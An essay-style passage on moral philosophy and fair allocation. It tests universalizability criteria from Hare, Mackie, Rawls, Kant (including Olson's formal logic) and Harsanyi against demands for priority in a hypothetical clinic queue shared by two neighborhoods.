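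The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further doubts. Hare needs the meaning of "I" to guarantee that anyone who imagines being Napoleon thereby gives weight to Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo, and it is hard to see how he could prove this from the logic of the word. He also never settled which desires count. If they include external preferences (preferences about what other people get), Carl's view of Valley goes into the sum. Counting only desires about a person's own experiences would exclude it, but nothing in the meaning of "ought" requires that restriction. Hare's later theory is therefore no longer a test that demands can fail. Unless he adds the restriction, Carl's demand counts as much as any other desire of the same strength.

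### Mackie's three stages

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie separated three things people mean by universalizing a judgment. In the first stage, the speaker removes names and words like "I", on the ground that being one individual and not another makes no moral difference. In the second, the speaker imagines changing places with the other person but keeps their own tastes and values. In the third, the speaker takes on the other person's tastes and ideals as well. Carl passes the second stage but fails the third, because a sick man in Valley presumably doesn't share his reverence for the founders.

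| Demand | Where it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Put me first" | First stage | "Me" picks out an individual |
| "Put Hill first" | First stage; in Carl's version, the third | It names Hill; Carl replaces the name with a description and accepts the result |
| "Put each person's own group first" | Second stage if the majority decides the queue; otherwise the third | A Hill resident would get nothing in Valley; people with no loyalty to a group reject the ideal behind it |
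| "Put those in most pain first" | Neither of the first two; open to dispute at the third | Someone who believes in a weighted lottery, or in treating children first, would object |
| "Put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's" | First stage as worded; restated, possibly the second | If the priority is absolute, a Hill patient in agony waits behind a Valley patient with a cough |

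Almost no rule passes the third stage unchanged, because nearly every rule conflicts with somebody's ideals. A designer who discounted every demand that failed there would have to discount the pain rule too. The third stage is therefore more useful for finding compromises than for deciding which demands to discount. The second stage is a more practical standard, although Carl's demand passes it.

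Changing places with everyone also doesn't lead automatically to Hare's method of adding up desires. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Mackie (1984) objects that adding up interests fails to respect the separateness of persons, and proposes that each person has basic rights, including rights to life and health. On that view, a Valley patient keeps her claim to treatment even though 60 people would prefer her to wait.

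### Rawls's five constraints

John Rawls set a weaker requirement than Hare and justified it differently. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts from the role of principles of justice, which is to adjust the claims that people make on their institutions and on one another. He thinks this role makes it reasonable to impose five formal constraints on any such principle, and he expressly declines to derive them from the meaning of "morality".

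- **Generality:** people can state the principle without proper names or rigged descriptions. (Hare's word for the absence of names is "universal".)
- **Universality:** the principle holds for everyone simply as a moral person, and does not defeat itself when everyone acts on it.
- **Publicity:** everyone knows the principle, and people judge it partly by the effects of that knowledge.
- **Ordering:** the principle ranks conflicting claims.
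- **Finality:** there is no higher standard to appeal to once people have reasoned correctly from it.

Together these constraints exclude three kinds of egoism. The first, first-person dictatorship, holds that everyone should serve my interests. Everyone could obey this principle, so it satisfies universality, but the word "my" violates generality. "Put me first" is a limited version of this principle. The second is free-riding, where someone thinks that everyone else should follow the rules while he does as he likes. Ana would be a free-rider if she wanted the others to line up in order of pain but let her walk in. Generality excludes free-riding too, because the free-rider needs a name, a pronoun or a rigged description to exempt himself.

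General egoism is the principle that all people may pursue their own aims as they please. It contains no names, so it passes Rawls's generality constraint. Rawls excludes it by the ordering constraint because it doesn't rank competing claims, which leaves the outcome to force and cunning. "Put each person's own group first" is the same principle applied to groups, and it fails for the same reason.

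Under Rawls's ordering requirement, a ranking must rest on relevant facts about people, not on their social position or their ability to coerce, so he rejects trial by combat even though it produces a winner. He makes the same point against a piece of game theory by R. B. Braithwaite about two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. Letting Hill's and Valley's demands compete at full weight has a similar weakness, because it puts Hill first in the queue for being larger, and its size has no bearing on who is ill. A vote isn't a threat, and there may be good reasons to respect one, but those reasons can't rest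 on the relative strength of the two sides.

Probably the best argument for discounting comes from finality. Rawls says that people who have reasoned through the principles have already allowed for their own interests, and cannot "count them a second time" because they dislike the result. If the clinic has compared Ana's pain with everyone else's and placed her fourth, it would be counting the same interest again if it let her go first because she demanded it. Publicity binds the designer, so if the system discounts some demands, the residents should be able to know that it does and which ones.

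The five constraints only shorten the list of candidates, and Rawls says all the traditional theories of justice satisfy them. To choose among the remaining candidates, he imagines people behind a veil of ignorance, who do not know their place in society, their abilities or even their own idea of a good life. (Harsanyi asked a related question, about what people would choose with an equal chance of being anyone.) Ana would not know whether she was in agony, and Carl would not know that he admired the founders, so he could not insist on their privileges. The veil deals with the fanatic more cleanly than either of Hare's attempts, but it changes the test from whether Carl accepts his rule from the other side to whether people who knew nothing about themselves would choose it.

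### From a failed test to no weight

These tests suggest an argument for ignoring some demands altogether:

1. A shared system needs a rule for ranking people's competing claims.
2. A demand is a moral claim only if the speaker accepts the same rule with the roles exchanged.
3. A demand that is not a moral claim should have no weight in the choice of the rule.
4. So a demand that fails the role swap should have no weight in the choice of the rule.

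The first premise holds for the clinic, where even a lottery counts as a rule. It doesn't apply when one person's setting leaves nobody else worse off, such as when a chatbot remembers each user's tastes.

Hare defended the second premise as a fact about language, but MacIntyre and Locke gave reasons to doubt it. Peter Singer thought the dispute about defining "moral" was unimportant, since no definition can make people care about what it covers. The premise is easier to defend on Rawls's terms, because whatever "moral" means, a rule that its own advocate would reject from the other side is a poor way to settle a dispute between the two sides. Even so, whether a demand fails depends on who makes it as well as how it is worded. Carl and his neighbor could submit identical words and only one of them would fail, so a designer who wants to apply the premise has to ask people what they would accept.

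The third premise is the weak one. "I need an appointment" isn't a moral claim either, yet a clinic exists to respond to it. A demand can also carry information. If Ana writes only "put me first", that may be the only sign that she is in agony. The clinic loses nothing by ignoring the demand if it has already recorded her pain, but if it has collected only people's preferred schedules, it will overlook her pain.

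Another objection is democratic. Elections count selfish votes in full because each citizen has a right to an equal say, whatever their motives. Someone who sees the clinic consultation this way can agree that Ana has given no good reason and still insist that the town must count her input.

A narrower premise avoids the first of these problems: once a system has counted everyone's interests and any facts they offer, a demand that fails the role swap gives it no further reason to favor the speaker. This premise follows from Rawls's point about counting interests twice. In the scoring formula, it sets $d_i$ to 0 and leaves $I_i(x)$ unchanged. It does not resolve the democrat's objection, which is about who has the authority to set $d_i$.

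Passing the test shows that a speaker is consistent, which is a reason not to discount the demand for inconsistency but no reason to adopt it. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, held that universalizability is a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows. "First come, first served", "draw lots" and "put those in most pain first" can all pass, although they produce different queues, and Carl's rule can pass too. A town worried about people like Carl would need further protection, such as a guaranteed minimum of care for everyone.

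### How often people reason this way

If the public already reasons by universalization, a discount based on it might seem natural to the people it affects. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested when people reason this way. They focused on threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In their main story, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a more powerful hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, nothing happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will.

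In one version, none of the other vacationers is interested in the hook. In the second, they would all like to use it but have decided not to. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions, yet in a sample of about 600 people, 76 percent found it acceptable in the first and only 44 percent in the second. In another experiment, with 250 people, every vacationer was interested in the hook, and the researchers varied whether heavy use would harm the fish. John's act was acceptable to 93 percent of participants when heavy use would be harmless and to 51 percent when it would be harmful.

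The researchers explain this with a model in which people compare a world where nobody feels free to do the act with a world where everybody does:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and $U(n)$ is how well things go when $n$ people do it. $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and $\beta$ sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but $n_i$ is small in that case because everyone is already free to become one and few want to.

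Participants also cared about everyone's welfare, not just John's. When John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 percent as more people became interested.

Many participants did not reason this way. When Levine and colleagues gave the same people several versions of the story, 55 percent found John's act acceptable every time and 18 percent found it unacceptable every time. The remaining 27 percent changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people crossed the threshold. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern. Of the 180 who heard both a low-interest and a high-interest story, 79 percent gave the same answer to both, 14 percent switched in the direction the model predicts and 6 percent switched the other way.

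These are collective-action cases, and jumping a queue is a different kind of wrong. One extra fisherman harms nobody, but one person who jumps a queue immediately pushes someone else back. In a further experiment, about 130 people read short stories of wrongdoing and judged which explanations were convincing. For threshold cases, they endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 percent of responses. For stories about unfairness, such as refusing to share, they endorsed it in only 29 percent, but endorsed "because that was unfair" in 87 percent. Residents of the town would probably object to "put me first" as unfair too. Their sense of unfairness may well involve imagining the other person's position, but the experiments did not test that. A designer who wants to explain a discount to the public would do better to talk about fairness than to ask what would happen if everyone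 did the same.

### A formal logic for Kant's test

Olson has translated the practical reading of Kant's test into a formal logic, with the aim of letting AI systems judge actions without a built-in list of moral rules. The logic has operators for an agent doing something, willing something, acting for a purpose, and causing a result. In its version of the false promise, Karli plans to deceive Jan in order to get money for travel. A substitution procedure replaces the names with variables and turns her maxim into a universal law:

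$$\forall a\,\big[\text{Wills}(a, \text{HasTravelMoney}(a)) \rightarrow \exists b\ \text{Does}(a, \text{falsePromise}(b))\big]$$

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The central rule then defines when a maxim $M$ is permissible for an agent $a$, given a set of background facts $\Gamma$:

$$\Gamma \vdash \text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot$$

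The maxim is permissible if no contradiction ($\bot$) follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law, $UL(M)$. For Karli, Olson supplies three facts: someone else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. It follows that Karli wills a world in which her promise does not get her the money, but because she acts on her maxim, she also wills that it does. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone, and the logic can be used to distinguish a contradiction in conception from a contradiction in the will.

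The same procedure would apply to Ana's maxim. Replacing her name with a variable gives the law that everyone who wants to be first asks to be first. This law produces a contradiction when combined with the facts that somebody else wants to be first and that asking works only if nobody else asks. Without those facts, there would be no contradiction and her demand would be classified as permissible, so missing knowledge favors whoever is making the demand.

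For "put Hill first", the procedure replaces "Hill" with a variable too, so everyone who wants a particular neighborhood to come first asks for that. The result depends on how the programmer describes the clinic. If a request succeeds only when nobody asks for a different neighborhood, the maxim is impermissible. If the larger neighborhood always wins and Hill is larger, its residents get what they asked for and no contradiction appears. The test is still biased toward majorities when formalized, although the bias becomes explicit.

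The logic also takes the maxim as given, which Olson calls a sincere limitation. Karli's murder of Jan can truthfully be described as destroying a collection of cells, and the logic might classify a maxim that uses this description as permissible.

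## Demands reworded to pass, and named groups with a good case

A Hill resident whose demand is rejected because it names Hill can submit "put people living above 200 meters first" instead. If every house in Hill is above 200 meters and every house in Valley is below, both demands produce the same queue. A test that only checks for names would accept the new wording. It would also reject "put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's", even though that demand gives a reason worth considering. A designer has to avoid both errors, but some ways of preventing one make the other more likely.

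### Why banning names is not enough

Legal theorists have the same difficulty with the idea that laws should be general. Gowder (2016), in *The strong version of the rule of law*, argues that a ban on laws that name people has no stable stopping point. If a legislature may not forbid Thomas Wentworth to work as a lawyer, it makes no sense to let it list every member of the Wentworth family, so the ban has to cover lists. It also has to cover "the person who lives at 1640 Attainder Lane", since otherwise the legislature could always find a description that fits only its target. But a ban that covers groups and descriptions threatens every law that applies to some class of people. The idea of a name doesn't explain why a law barring Jews from England is worse than one barring people under 21 from buying alcohol.

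The economist Friedrich Hayek suggested that lawmakers should not know whom their laws will affect. Gowder answers that legislators who conscript all redheads know whom they are conscripting, even if they couldn't name one of them. Whoever wrote the 200-meter demand is in the same position. Telling officials to treat like cases alike doesn't help either, because any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Gowder concludes that someone has to judge which differences are relevant, and that nobody can do this from the wording alone.

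Rawls bans rigged descriptions along with names, but he never defines "rigged" and admits that doing so raises deep philosophical difficulties. He can leave the term vague because the people in his thought experiment don't know who they are, so they couldn't tailor a principle to themselves. The town's residents know exactly how high up they live, so they could tailor a demand to their own elevation.

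Rawls also shows that a description can single out one individual without being rigged. John Locke held that a created being has a duty to obey its creator. In the world as Locke saw it, this principle gives authority to God alone, but it is still general because it includes the reason for the duty. The altitude rule is suspicious because nobody has explained what altitude has to do with seeing a doctor. Favoring only Hill would not be enough to condemn it.

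### The problem of relevant descriptions

Moral philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Elizabeth Anscombe raised it against Kant in 1958. According to O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*, Anscombe complained that Kant never considered that someone might relevantly describe a lie as anything other than a lie. The same act might also be protecting a friend or keeping a secret, and a maxim may pass Kant's test under one description and fail under another. O'Neill's chapter *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014) explains that every act falls under indefinitely many principles, so a test of principles can tell people what to do only if all of those principles pass, all fail, or there is a way to pick out the one to test.

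O'Neill, who first published the book in 1975 under the name Onora Nell, solves this by testing the maxim on which the person actually acts. People are not allowed to choose whichever true description of their act passes. The Hill resident's actual maxim is to get Hill's patients seen first, however she words her demand. Altitude is only her means of doing so, since she would raise the line to 250 meters if Valley families moved into new houses at 220.

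O'Neill's solution works well for people examining their own conduct, but a designer reading a thousand comments can't see anyone's maxim. People can also act sincerely on a maxim that leaves out what matters. Someone might honestly believe that living on high ground shows good character and deserves a reward. His actual maxim is about altitude, so O'Neill's solution gives no reason to replace it. Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, argues that Kant's formula seems to require a separate ability to notice what is morally important, but that anyone who had this ability would not need the formula. Schumski proposes treating the formula itself as Kant's account of that ability.

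Olson's simpler precaution is to leave a person's circumstances out of the maxim in the formal version of Kant's test, because people could tailor those circumstances to get the verdict they want. At the clinic, this would block "when I live above 200 meters, I will ask to go first". It would also remove "because its clinic was closed" from Valley's demand, which is the only part that could justify the demand.

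Gowder's solution is nearly the opposite of O'Neill's. He thinks a law is general if a public reason for it exists, even if nobody who enacted it had that reason in mind. A public reason is one we can reasonably expect everyone, including those who lose out, to accept as free and equal citizens. If snow closed the upper roads for weeks every winter, that would be a reason to give people who live there earlier appointments in the fall, even if the resident who proposed the altitude rule cared only about her neighbors.

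Gowder's approach suits a designer better, because the rule affects patients whatever its author's motives were. Suspicion about motives is still a good reason to check whether the argument supports the exact line the author drew. Snow might justify priority for the half of Hill that loses its road and for a few Valley farms at the end of a bad track, but not for everyone above 200 meters.

### What it costs to disguise a demand

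People who have to argue in general terms seldom stop pursuing their own interests. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster describes how political parties tend to want the electoral system that helps them but defend it on other grounds. Large parties defend majority voting as a source of stable government, and small parties defend proportional representation as more democratic. In the debate over representation at the Philadelphia convention of 1787, small states appealed to equality between states and large states to equality between voters. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, describes this as hiding an interest behind an "impartial equivalent".

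Such equivalents are easy to find. In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), Elster repeats his estimate that people bargaining over wages have well over a hundred plausible norms to choose from, so only an unlucky or inept group would find none that supported a larger share for itself. One sign of disguise is a number that someone chose to produce a particular result. Elster gives the example of state colleges that award applicants points for various disadvantages and may set the points to admit a preset number of minority students. Choosing a number this way means that the stated criterion isn't the real reason, though it doesn't prove that the aim is bad.

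Disguising a demand also limits what people can ask for, and Elster identifies two constraints. One is consistency, because people are worse off if others see them drop a principle when it stops helping them. If the Hill resident argues that remote houses should come first, she can't easily object when a remote Valley farm claims the same priority. Elster calls the other the imperfection constraint. A principle that matches the speaker's interest too neatly looks self-serving, so she has to choose one that fits less well.

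Suppose the 200-meter line covers all 60 Hill residents and nobody in Valley, while "people who live more than 20 minutes' walk from the clinic" covers 45 in Hill and 10 in Valley. The walking rule is easier to defend in public, but under it 15 Hill residents lose priority and 10 Valley residents gain it. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, calls this kind of effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

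These constraints are weak where a general description matches a group almost perfectly, as it often does in a segregated town. They also depend on an audience. If residents fill in an online form alone and the system gives less weight to demands that name who would benefit, they have a reason to disguise their demands, but nobody will hold them to what they wrote. Publishing the comments would help, though Elster warns that publicity has drawbacks. In the French assembly of 1789, where debates were public, many members spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret and found it easier to change their minds.

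A principle that benefits its author may still be sincere. Elster points out that if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain anything by appealing to it. People also sometimes argue against their own interests. After Communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first election under majority voting, but it chose a proportional system so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats.

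### Named groups with a good case

Valley's demand names a neighborhood because that neighborhood suffered the loss. Many real claims name a group for the same reason, and people who hear only the demand can easily mistake them for favoritism.

Fishing rights in Washington State are an example. In treaties of the 1850s, Native American tribes gave up most of their land there but kept the right to fish in their accustomed places "in common with" the settlers. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that this entitled the tribes to as much as half of the harvestable salmon and steelhead, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979. The demand "Give the tribes half the fish" names a group, but it rests on the general principle that people who give up land in return for a lasting right should get what the other side promised. Other fishers can test this principle by imagining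 that their own families had given up land on those terms. Rawls allows for such cases because he thinks principles that hold for everyone can give some people special duties and obligations.

Claims for reparations work similarly, but stating the grounds for a claim can change who benefits. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 gave $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the US government had interned during the Second World War, on the grounds that it had imprisoned them without charge because of their ancestry. The government had done the same to about 2,200 people of Japanese descent whom it brought from Latin America, mostly from Peru. The act excluded most of them because they had not been citizens or permanent residents, and a 1998 settlement offered them $5,000 each. Anyone who supported the original payments on the stated grounds had a reason to support equal payments for this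 group.

The case for disability access rests on a present need. Gowder compares a law that reserves the front seats of a bus for disabled people with one that sends Black people to the back. Both sort passengers into groups. To tell them apart, he asks what attitudes a legislator, a person who must obey and the wider community would each have to hold to find the law reasonable. A passenger who gives up a front seat can do so by accepting that everyone should be able to use the bus, but a Black passenger could make sense of the segregation law only by accepting that Black people are inferior. Identifying the need also clarifies whom the seating rule should cover. If the aim is to help people who can't safely stand, the rule should cover someone with a broken leg and may not need to cover a deaf commuter.

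### A procedure for restating demands

These examples suggest a way to deal with disguised demands and justified group claims together. The designer can take each demand through five steps:

1. Find the ground the speaker offers, and check any facts it relies on.
2. Replace the names and pronouns with the properties that the ground cites.
3. Exchange the groups, so that each has the properties the other had.
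4. Ask whether the speaker still accepts the rule.
5. Check whether those properties matter to the good being shared.

The fourth step needs care, because people can accept a rule for the wrong reason. At the Philadelphia convention, Elbridge Gerry proposed limiting the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the West. George Mason argued that if western states joined, the others must treat them as equals. Elster notes that Sherman appealed to the delegates' interest in their families, and only Mason appealed to fairness. A Hill resident who accepts the exchanged rule only because her children may move to Valley would reject it if they decided to stay. The designer should ask her whether she would still accept the rule if her children stayed in Hill.

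**"Put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's."** The town's budget records can confirm the closure. The restated rule gives priority to any neighborhood that lost its clinic to pay for another's, and most people who made this demand for Valley would probably accept it for Hill too. The closure is also clearly relevant, since it reduced access to the care the town is now sharing. But it doesn't justify giving Valley priority for all ten appointments. If Valley's old clinic provided three appointments a week, the town could reserve three for Valley and give them to the residents in the most pain.

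**"Put people living above 200 meters first."** The resident gives no reason for this demand, so the designer has to ask for one. Suppose she says that people up there struggle to reach the clinic in winter. The restated rule gives priority to anyone with that problem, including Valley residents who have no car. If she accepts this, the town has a sensible rule that no longer gives everyone in Hill priority. If she insists on altitude itself, and would do so even if Valley stood higher than Hill, she passes the fourth step but fails the fifth.

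**"Put Hill first, because Hill pays most of the clinic's costs."** This demand is doubtful because paying more may not justify priority at a public clinic. Suppose the records show that Hill pays 70 percent of the taxes that fund the clinic. The restated rule is that the neighborhood that pays more comes first, and a Hill resident might sincerely accept it even if Valley were the richer of the two. People who paid to build a private swimming pool can reasonably expect to use it before others do. But taxes for a public clinic usually depend on what people can afford, and poorer people are no less likely to fall ill. Hill's case would be stronger if both neighborhoods had voted on a special clinic tax and Valley had refused to pay it. It is weaker because the town closed Valley's clinic to help pay for this one, so Valley contributed too.

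On those facts, Hill's demand should probably count for less. But a designer who decides this has taken a position on how a town should pay for health care, and should tell the residents so.

### Who states the ground

Many people will give no reason for their demands. Twenty Valley residents might write only "put Valley first" because everyone in town knows about the closure. On Gowder's view, a good reason counts whether or not the person making the demand thought of it, so these residents shouldn't lose out for leaving it unsaid. Someone else then has to supply the reason. A language model could do so, but if asked to turn "put Hill first" into a general principle, it might produce the altitude rule and disguise a demand that its author had stated openly.

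The designer can reduce this risk by searching equally hard for reasons on every side, checking the facts, and showing each person their reworded demand before counting it. People should be able to reject a reason that isn't theirs. If they do, the designer can still consider it as an argument, but shouldn't record it as their view.

A test that relies on what each person writes favors articulate people, even when their case is poor. In the earlier vote, the pain rule, with 30 backers, beats Hill's 45 and Valley's 25 once the designer halves the weight of demands that name a neighborhood. Suppose one skilled writer in Hill drafts the altitude rule and all 45 Hill supporters copy it, while only five of Valley's supporters mention the closure. If the designer judges only the wording, Hill wins because it had a better writer, with 45 to the pain rule's 30 and Valley's 15.

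The designer can prevent this by judging each ground once and applying the result to everyone who makes the same demand. Valley's 25 supporters then count in full because five of them explained the closure. The altitude rule fails the fifth step, so Hill's total falls back to 22.5, and the pain rule wins again with 30.

The designer can also accept grounds that people express in other ways, such as stories. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the essay "Communication and the Other" (1996) that norms of public debate favor formal, general and unemotional speech, which gives an advantage to educated and confident people. She wanted stories to count as well. A Valley mother who describes taking two buses with a feverish child has explained how the closure harmed her without stating a principle.

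### Young's objection to impartial standards

Young also made a more basic criticism in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that nobody can reason without a standpoint, and that the ideal of impartiality helps dominant groups present their own viewpoint as everyone's. Suppose the clinic system estimates patients' pain from records of their past visits. Valley's residents have made fewer visits since their clinic closed, so the system would underestimate their pain, even though its method looks neutral and names no neighborhood. Hill's residents might never notice, because the records describe them accurately.

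Imagining a role swap can introduce the same bias. In "Asymmetrical Reciprocity" (1997), Young discusses Oregon's plan to ration publicly funded health care, which drew on a telephone survey. When interviewers asked people to imagine being blind or using a wheelchair, many said they would rather be dead. People with disabilities tend to rate their own lives much more highly. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan for discriminating against disabled people. Young concludes that people who try to imagine someone else's position often project their own fears onto it, and would learn more by asking questions and listening.

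One reply is that Young's criticism relies on impartiality. The complaint that a standard secretly favors Hill would not trouble someone who sees nothing wrong with favoring Hill. Her proposals can also be stated without naming any group. She identifies oppressed groups by five conditions, including exploitation and powerlessness, and argues that groups in those conditions should have guaranteed representation and a veto over policies that directly affect them. People can disagree with this rule, but it applies to any group in the same position, so it would still hold if the groups traded places.

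The reply successfully defends impartiality as an aim, but it does not show that any particular group can judge impartially what is relevant. Gowder's standard is open to Young's criticism here because it bases what people can reasonably accept on their community's shared understandings. He allows that a society that treated nonbelievers as equals could still favor the dominant religion in its laws. But he holds that a law that expresses some people's inferiority is wrong even if everyone in the community, including those people, endorses it. That limit would protect Valley from open contempt, but not from medical records that nobody in Hill thought to question.

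Valley's residents therefore need a say in the fifth step, where the designer decides which properties matter. They should also help with the exchange of groups, because Hill residents who imagine losing their clinic may think only of a longer drive, while people in Valley can say how many of them have no car.

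## Harsanyi's view: count the interest, set aside the extra weight

Restating demands and judging the grounds for them takes a lot of work, and people will dispute the results. John Harsanyi's theory suggests a simpler method, in which the clinic would count what an appointment does for each patient, give every patient's interest the same weight, and ignore requests to weigh anyone more heavily. Harsanyi tried to base this impartiality on the theory of rational choice. His arguments explain how a judge can be impartial, but the people whose preferences the judge adds up may still be partial themselves.

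### Personal and moral preferences

In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi holds that each person has two very different sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behavior. Most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, but they give more weight to the interests of the person, family and friends than to those of strangers. Moral preferences guide people's thinking in the possibly very rare moments when they force themselves to be impartial. By definition, moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, including the person's own.

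Harsanyi imagines a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire under one and would probably be a badly paid official under the other. This may be a reasonable personal preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. In Harsanyi's view, an evaluation loses its moral status if personal interests unduly influence it. The man's interest still counts, because anyone who compares the two systems impartially has to include his satisfying life under capitalism as one life among many.

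The demand "Put me first" divides in the same way. Ana's interest in seeing a doctor goes into the sum at full weight. Her wish that the clinic treat this interest as more important than Ben's equal interest is a personal preference, so it has no bearing on a moral choice of weights. The designer doesn't need to find out what Ana would accept if she and Ben changed places. So Carl, who sincerely believes that the founders' descendants deserve priority, gets no advantage over his neighbor, who admits she would object if she lived in Valley.

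### An equal chance of being anyone

To form a moral preference, Harsanyi proposes, a person should choose as if she had the same chance of occupying every position in society. She doesn't have to be ignorant of her real position, but she must do her best to disregard it. If there are $n$ people with utility levels $U_1$ to $U_n$, she has a chance of $1/n$ of ending up with each level. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which means multiplying each possible utility by its probability and adding the results:

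$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j$$

So she will rank social arrangements by average utility. When the population is fixed, this gives the same ranking as total utility.

Suppose the town can afford one of two health projects. Project A gives each of Hill's 60 residents 1 unit of benefit and Valley nothing. Project B gives each of Valley's 40 residents 2 units and Hill nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any resident has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 unit from project A and a 40 percent chance of gaining 2 units from project B. Her expected gains are 0.6 and 0.8 units, so she chooses project B. Project B also has the larger total gain for the town, 80 units compared with 60.

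The judge also has to imagine having each person's tastes, education and values. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who hates seafood and so misjudges how much a fish lover enjoys a meal. But if Ben is devoted to Valley, she has to take on that devotion along with his other values, so assuming an equal chance of being anyone removes her own favoritism but not other people's.

Harsanyi published this model in 1953. Rawls later developed the veil of ignorance independently, and Harsanyi thought the two models were almost identical in their assumptions. The models lead to different conclusions because Rawls avoids numerical probabilities and judges each arrangement by its worst position, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi considered maximin highly irrational. Maximin doesn't help choose between the two projects, since each leaves some residents with nothing.

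### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other main argument makes weaker moral assumptions. He published it in 1955, and the 1977 essay states it with three axioms:

1. Each individual's personal preferences are rational.
2. The moral preferences of the person making the judgment are rational.
3. If at least one person prefers one option to another, and nobody has the opposite preference, the judge morally prefers it too.

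"Rational" here means satisfying the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, such as ranking all options consistently. These axioms allow economists to measure utility by offering people gambles. If Ana is indifferent between a painkiller for certain and a 70 percent chance of a cure, the painkiller has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where no treatment is 0 and a cure is 1. Economists call this von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, after the two people who put it on a formal footing in 1944. From the three axioms, Harsanyi proved that the judge's ranking must take the form

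$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i U_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $a_i$ is the weight the judge gives it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* why the utilities must be added, using an example with two people and some fruit. Their argument also works for Ana and Ben at the clinic. The moral scale runs from 0, where both go untreated, to 1, where both recover completely. A painkiller has utility $a$ for Ana and $b$ for Ben, and $x$ is the unknown moral value of giving one to each of them.

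The clinic could flip a coin and give both patients a painkiller on heads and neither on tails, or it could give a painkiller to Ana on heads and to Ben on tails. Either way, each patient has a 50 percent chance of getting one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a version of the third axiom in which options that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the two coin flips have the same moral value.

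The value of treating both or neither is $x/2$. To value the other coin flip, let $w$ be the moral value of curing only Ana and $v$ the value of curing only Ben. When a choice affects only Ana, the moral ranking must follow hers, so giving her alone a painkiller is worth $aw$. Giving Ben alone a painkiller is worth $bv$. The coin flip is worth half of each, which gives $x/2 = (aw + bv)/2$, or

$$x = aw + bv$$

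A rule that doesn't add utilities can go against everyone's wishes. Suppose the clinic favors equality by adding the square roots of people's utilities. It can give Ana and Ben 4 units of utility each, or flip a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Both prefer the coin flip, which gives each an expected utility of 5. But the square-root rule scores the equal division at 4 and the coin flip at about 3.2, so the clinic would choose the equal division. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third axiom in such cases. They can say that the clinic would be right to refuse a gamble that is certain to leave one patient with nothing.

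*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that must combine everyone's preferences. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The post recommends putting people's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, because an AI that did anything else could make a choice that was bad for everyone. This is a good reason to add utilities, but it doesn't determine the common scale, and the choice of scale can favor some people over others.

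### Where equal weights come from

The three axioms allow unequal weights. A designer who multiplied every Hill resident's utility by 1.5 would score project A at 90 and project B at 80, and would choose project A. This ranking is consistent and never overrides a unanimous preference, so it satisfies all three axioms even though it favors Hill.

Harsanyi rules out unequal weights with a fourth axiom, symmetry, which requires the judge to treat all individuals' utilities alike, so that all the weights $a_i$ are equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a similar principle, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when people swap levels of well-being. Greaves accepts the criticism that, without such a premise, Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

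The fourth axiom, symmetry, requires that the result stay the same when people swap roles. Its function in Harsanyi's sum is roughly that of the ban on proper names in Rawls's formal constraints. Someone who thinks Hill's residents simply matter more will reject this axiom, so they won't be persuaded by the mathematics. But anyone who accepts all four axioms cannot consistently give Hill a larger weight.

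### How group loyalty changes the sum

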